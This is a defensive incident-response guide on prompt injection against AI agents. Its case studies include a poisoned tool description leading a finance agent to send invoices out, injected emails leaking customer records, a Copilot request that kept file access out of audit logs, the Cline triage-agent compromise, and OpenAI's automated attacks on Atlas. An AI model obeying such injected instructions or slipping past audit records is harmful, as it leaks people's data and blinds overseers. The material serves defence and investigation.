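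The poisoned text may also be in a tool's description, which tells the agent how to use the tool. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a finance agent connected to an outside invoice-checking service. The service's developer adds an instruction to the tool's description, telling the agent to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each check. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent sends the summary to a server the company had already approved. Every action is within the agent's permissions, so there may be no alert. Staff need a record of the tool description at the time of the attack to find the cause, and they have to disconnect the tool or restore the old description to fix the problem.

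A search for the email's hash finds only exact copies, so to find related attacks, staff should also search for the sender, the attacker's server and any distinctive phrases. If a trace contains the email but shows no contact with the server, the model may have resisted the injection. Contact with the server in a trace without the email suggests that the injection also came from a second source. The search has to cover the period before the first alert, since earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

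The saved email becomes a test case for the copy of the assistant that uses fake records. As with replays, one failed attack proves little. Even if the email fails in 60 out of 60 test runs, its true success rate could be as high as about 5%. Microsoft recommends a period of monitoring after each stage of repair.

### What staff can undo

Staff can simply discard an unsent draft. They can also restore a changed permission, delete a false note from the assistant's memory and recover a deleted file from a backup. They may be able to reclaim a refund, but if the assistant has sent a customer a misleading reply, staff can only send a correction.

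Nobody can recall data that has reached an attacker's server. The retailer can revoke a stolen key to make the copy useless, but this doesn't undo anything the attacker has already done with it. It can also warn customer 20417 about likely scams and offer a new account number, but there is no way to revoke the customer's home address.

Some responses to an alert are harder to undo than others. If the alarm was false, staff can turn a paused tool back on or release a quarantined email within minutes. Permanently deleting the email or telling a customer that someone has stolen their data is harder to reverse.

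### The cost of delay

Suppose an attacker sends 20 injections an hour. The filter flags 18 of them, which the model ignores, and the other 2 pass unflagged and both succeed. If the campaign starts at the beginning of an hour, then:

leaks = leaks per hour × (hours until the alert + hours until containment)

An hourly alert followed by 30 minutes of triage allows 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3 leaks. Other arrangements give these averages:

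| Response | Time to containment | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly alert, 30 minutes of triage | 1.5 hours | 3 |
| Same alert at midnight, with triage starting at 8 a.m. | 9.5 hours | 19 |
| Hourly alert that pauses the fetch tool automatically | 1 hour | 2 |
| Count of the past 60 minutes, updated every minute, with an automatic pause | About 32 minutes | About 1 |
| Blocking scan that recognises 80% of the data, plus the hourly alert and triage | 1.5 hours | 0.6 |
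| Blocking scan that always recognises the data | Immediate | 0 |

The continuously updated count will raise more false alarms than the hourly one at the same threshold, because it has more chances to exceed that threshold.

The encoded record in the example would get past a blocking scan, so the retailer would again have 3 leaks. When the scan recognises a customer's record in an address and blocks the fetch, the blocked fetch is a strong signal, and staff can investigate it at once without waiting for the hourly count.

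The alert goes off only because of the 18 flagged emails. If the attacker sent only the 2 that work, the number of flagged emails would stay normal and the leaks would continue. When an attack needs only one email, containment can protect only later customers.

The retailer should therefore automate actions that prevent irreversible harm and are easy to reverse. The clearest example is blocking a fetch that contains a customer's record. Another is pausing all fetches from unlisted sites when the hourly alert goes off. False alarms would trigger this pause roughly once every two weeks. In the busiest hour, about 40 requests need such a fetch, so a false alarm that takes half an hour to clear would delay about 20 of them. In a real campaign, the pause would prevent one leak during working hours and 17 overnight.

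Staff should decide whether to delete emails permanently, close an account or notify customers, because these actions are hard to undo and waiting half an hour for a person to decide rarely makes the harm much worse.

### Alarms provoked by an attacker

An attacker can use automatic containment to shut down the service. The normal count is 8.5 flags an hour, and the alarm goes off at 18. If an attacker sent about 11 emails containing obvious injections in an hour and 90% were flagged, the expected count would rise to just over 18, and the alarm would go off more often than not. If the alarm suspended the whole assistant, those emails could halt 4,000 requests in the busiest hour, even if the model followed none of the injections.

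An attacker gains much less from this attack if the automatic response suspends only unlisted fetches. Before suspending anything larger, the retailer can require a different kind of signal, such as an outbound-scan hit or a series of refused tool calls. These signals are harder to fake than input flags because the attacker usually has to get the model to obey an injection first.

Attackers can also misdirect a narrow response. If the software blocks any sender who triggers several flags, an attacker can forge a real customer's address and lock that customer out. If it blocks every server named in a flagged email, an attacker can get the parcel carrier's site blocked by naming it in one. Automatic blocks should expire after an hour or so unless staff renew them.

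Attackers can also use false alarms as a diversion. Staff who spend five minutes reading each of forty obvious injections will be busy for more than three hours, and a less obvious attack could run in the meantime. Grouping near-identical flags lets staff read one email from each group.

### When the retailer has to report the leak

Article 33 of the GDPR currently requires an organisation that controls personal data to notify its data-protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*). The organisation need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high.

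The period starts when the retailer becomes aware of the theft, however long ago the data left. The retailer can't conclude from a rise in flagged emails alone that any data left, but it can from a trace with customer 20417's record in a fetched address. Weekends count, so if staff confirm the theft at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the retailer has until 4 p.m. on Monday. Someone deliberately stole the customer's name, address and phone number, so it would be hard to argue that the customer faces no risk.

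The retailer can report by then without having finished its investigation. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) says initial reports are necessarily very high-level, with a more detailed investigation and report to follow. But the first report should still give an approximate number of people and records where possible, and that estimate depends on the trace.

With a full trace, the retailer can report that one customer's name, address and phone number leaked, and can contact that customer. If the trace contains only tool names, the retailer knows that one lookup took place but not whose record it returned. It could then tell the authority that the attack probably affected one person, but it wouldn't know which of its million customers to warn. Without any trace, the retailer can't rule out that the attacker took every record the assistant was allowed to read.

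A second Digital Omnibus proposal, separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's duties, would extend the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents member states, backed both changes on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will start only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the 72-hour rule still applies. Under the higher threshold, the retailer would have to know what data left before it could decide whether to report.

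### Microsoft's two guides for investigators

Microsoft published a playbook in March 2026 for detecting and responding to what it calls prompt abuse. It has five steps: find out which AI tools employees use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate and respond, and maintain oversight. Its example scenario involves harm without a leak.

A finance analyst receives a link to an article on a trusted news site. The link ends with a # sign followed by an instruction to summarise the article as highly negative. Browsers never send this part of an address, called the fragment, to the website. The analyst asks an AI tool for a summary, the tool puts the whole address into its prompt, and the model writes a biased summary. The tool sends no data out and runs no code.

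The playbook relies on several Microsoft products for evidence. Defender for Cloud Apps detects AI tools an organization has not approved. Purview, a data-governance product, logs interactions with sensitive data and records which prompts and documents a tool handled. Sentinel, which combines security logs, links AI activity to web addresses and file access.

It would be hard to prove this attack from these records. The news site's logs never contain the fragment, and an unapproved tool may keep its prompts where the company cannot read them. The best remaining evidence is probably the email that delivered the link. The playbook's investigation also starts only after somebody notices a biased or unusual summary. Staff can discard that summary and generate another from a clean address, but they can't undo a decision the analyst has already based on the first one.

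Microsoft claims that with its recommended controls, hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries", but it reports no test. Removing fragments from URLs would block instructions hidden there, though an attacker could put the same instructions in the text of a web page.

Microsoft followed in June 2026 with a guide to reconstructing activity in Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services. Investigators first establish scope (who used the system, when, and through which service), then context (the files, emails and other resources the system accessed). They consider signals such as injection alerts last, in light of these findings.

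The guide relies mainly on metadata. According to Microsoft, a Copilot audit record includes the user, the time, the agent, each accessed resource with its sensitivity label, and a flag for suspected jailbreaks. TechInformed reports that these audit logs do not store the full text of prompts and responses, so investigators have to retrieve it through separate Purview tools. The jailbreak flag marks only a possible attack. More than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour are worth checking, but a heavy user or an automated process can also produce them.

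For Azure AI, investigators following the guide look for a credential-theft alert and a request to list the service's access keys within an hour of each other. If the key request follows the alert, someone may be using the stolen credential. Staff should replace the credential even if no such request appears.

TechInformed also notes that people can use some agents without logging in, which makes it hard to tie activity to a named user. The guide includes searches for finding these agents. The retailer has a similar problem because its assistant looks up every record through one service account. The retailer has to use the ticket number to link a lookup to a customer, and a forged email may still lead to the wrong person.

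When an employee is suspected of misusing Copilot, it makes sense to start the investigation with the user. In an indirect injection, however, the user named in the record is usually a victim, and the attacker wrote one of the resources that Copilot read. The list of accessed resources is therefore the most important part of the record, but it was unreliable until August 2025.

*Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* is a first-hand account of the fault from the security company Pistachio. On 4 July 2025, Pistachio's Zack Korman noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without any record of the file in the audit log. He found that he could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August and that it did not plan to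 inform customers.

For the period before the fix, a missing log entry does not prove that Copilot left a file unopened. An attacker could have made the same request through an injection, without controlling the user.

### A stolen token that Cline failed to revoke

A 2026 incident at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, shows how a response can go wrong after staff have identified the problem. According to the company's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline set up an agent in December 2025 to sort problem reports on its public GitHub repository. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so an injection in a report's title could run an attacker's code. That code could tamper with files shared with the nightly release process to steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

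The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and, after getting no response, published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials. Staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes software packages, and left the exposed one active. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one.

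In *Clinejection*, Khan (writing as adnanthekhan) reports that on 10 February he forwarded Cline an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working credentials. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything. But on 17 February, someone used a token that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed the agent OpenClaw. Cline replaced it with a clean version about eight hours later, but users had to remove OpenClaw from their own machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads in those eight hours.

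Cline used release records to determine what the attacker had published. It matched its extension releases to authorised build runs, compared its earlier npm packages with the source code, and found no other unauthorised release. A file-by-file comparison with the previous version showed that the tampered package differed only in its version number and the added installation command.

How the attacker got the token is less certain. Khan found signs of tampering in failed release runs between 31 January and 3 February. The agent was the most obvious route in, but Khan considered it unclear whether the intruder had used it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have exploited the flaw but does not identify an injection that did. The account relayed by LWN states as fact that the token came from an injected title, but neither first-hand report has enough evidence to establish this.

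Cline now requires staff to test a revoked credential instead of relying on a management page. The retailer should also try each old key and confirm that the service rejects it.

### How developers update their defences

The retailer can remove an email and narrow a permission, but only the model's developer can retrain the model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its web browser, Atlas. OpenAI trains a separate model to attack the agent:

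1. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full trace, including reasoning that OpenAI does not show to users.
3. The attacking model uses the trace to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards it for attacks that work.

In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent sends the resignation letter instead.

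OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed. It uses the traces to improve its monitoring, the instructions in the model's context and other safeguards. When it observes real attackers using a new technique, it can imitate it in the same process. OpenAI had already released a retrained model to all Atlas users when it published the post.

Microsoft says it responds in three stages. In the first hour, staff block known bad inputs, apply filters or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they use automated analysis to extend these measures to related attacks. Later, they change classifiers and models. Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs useful only as a stopgap, because attackers adapt.

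Outsiders can verify little of this. OpenAI's post includes a demonstration but no success rates from before and after the update, and Microsoft gives no measured response times. Researchers can try a published attack on the current product, but if it fails, a reworded version may still work. Changes to fixed rules are easier to check. For example, Anthropic removed its fetch tool's permission to follow links on fetched pages, and anyone can test whether the tool still opens them.

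OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns (Fortune, 2025). Researchers' disclosure dates give a rough idea of how quickly it makes repairs. OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and about three months to fix ZombieAgent after Radware reported them. Neither report mentioned real victims, so OpenAI may respond faster to an attack in progress.

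An operator that rents its model can test new versions itself. For example, the retailer can run its saved attack emails many times against each new version before switching, and keep the old version available in case the new one does worse.
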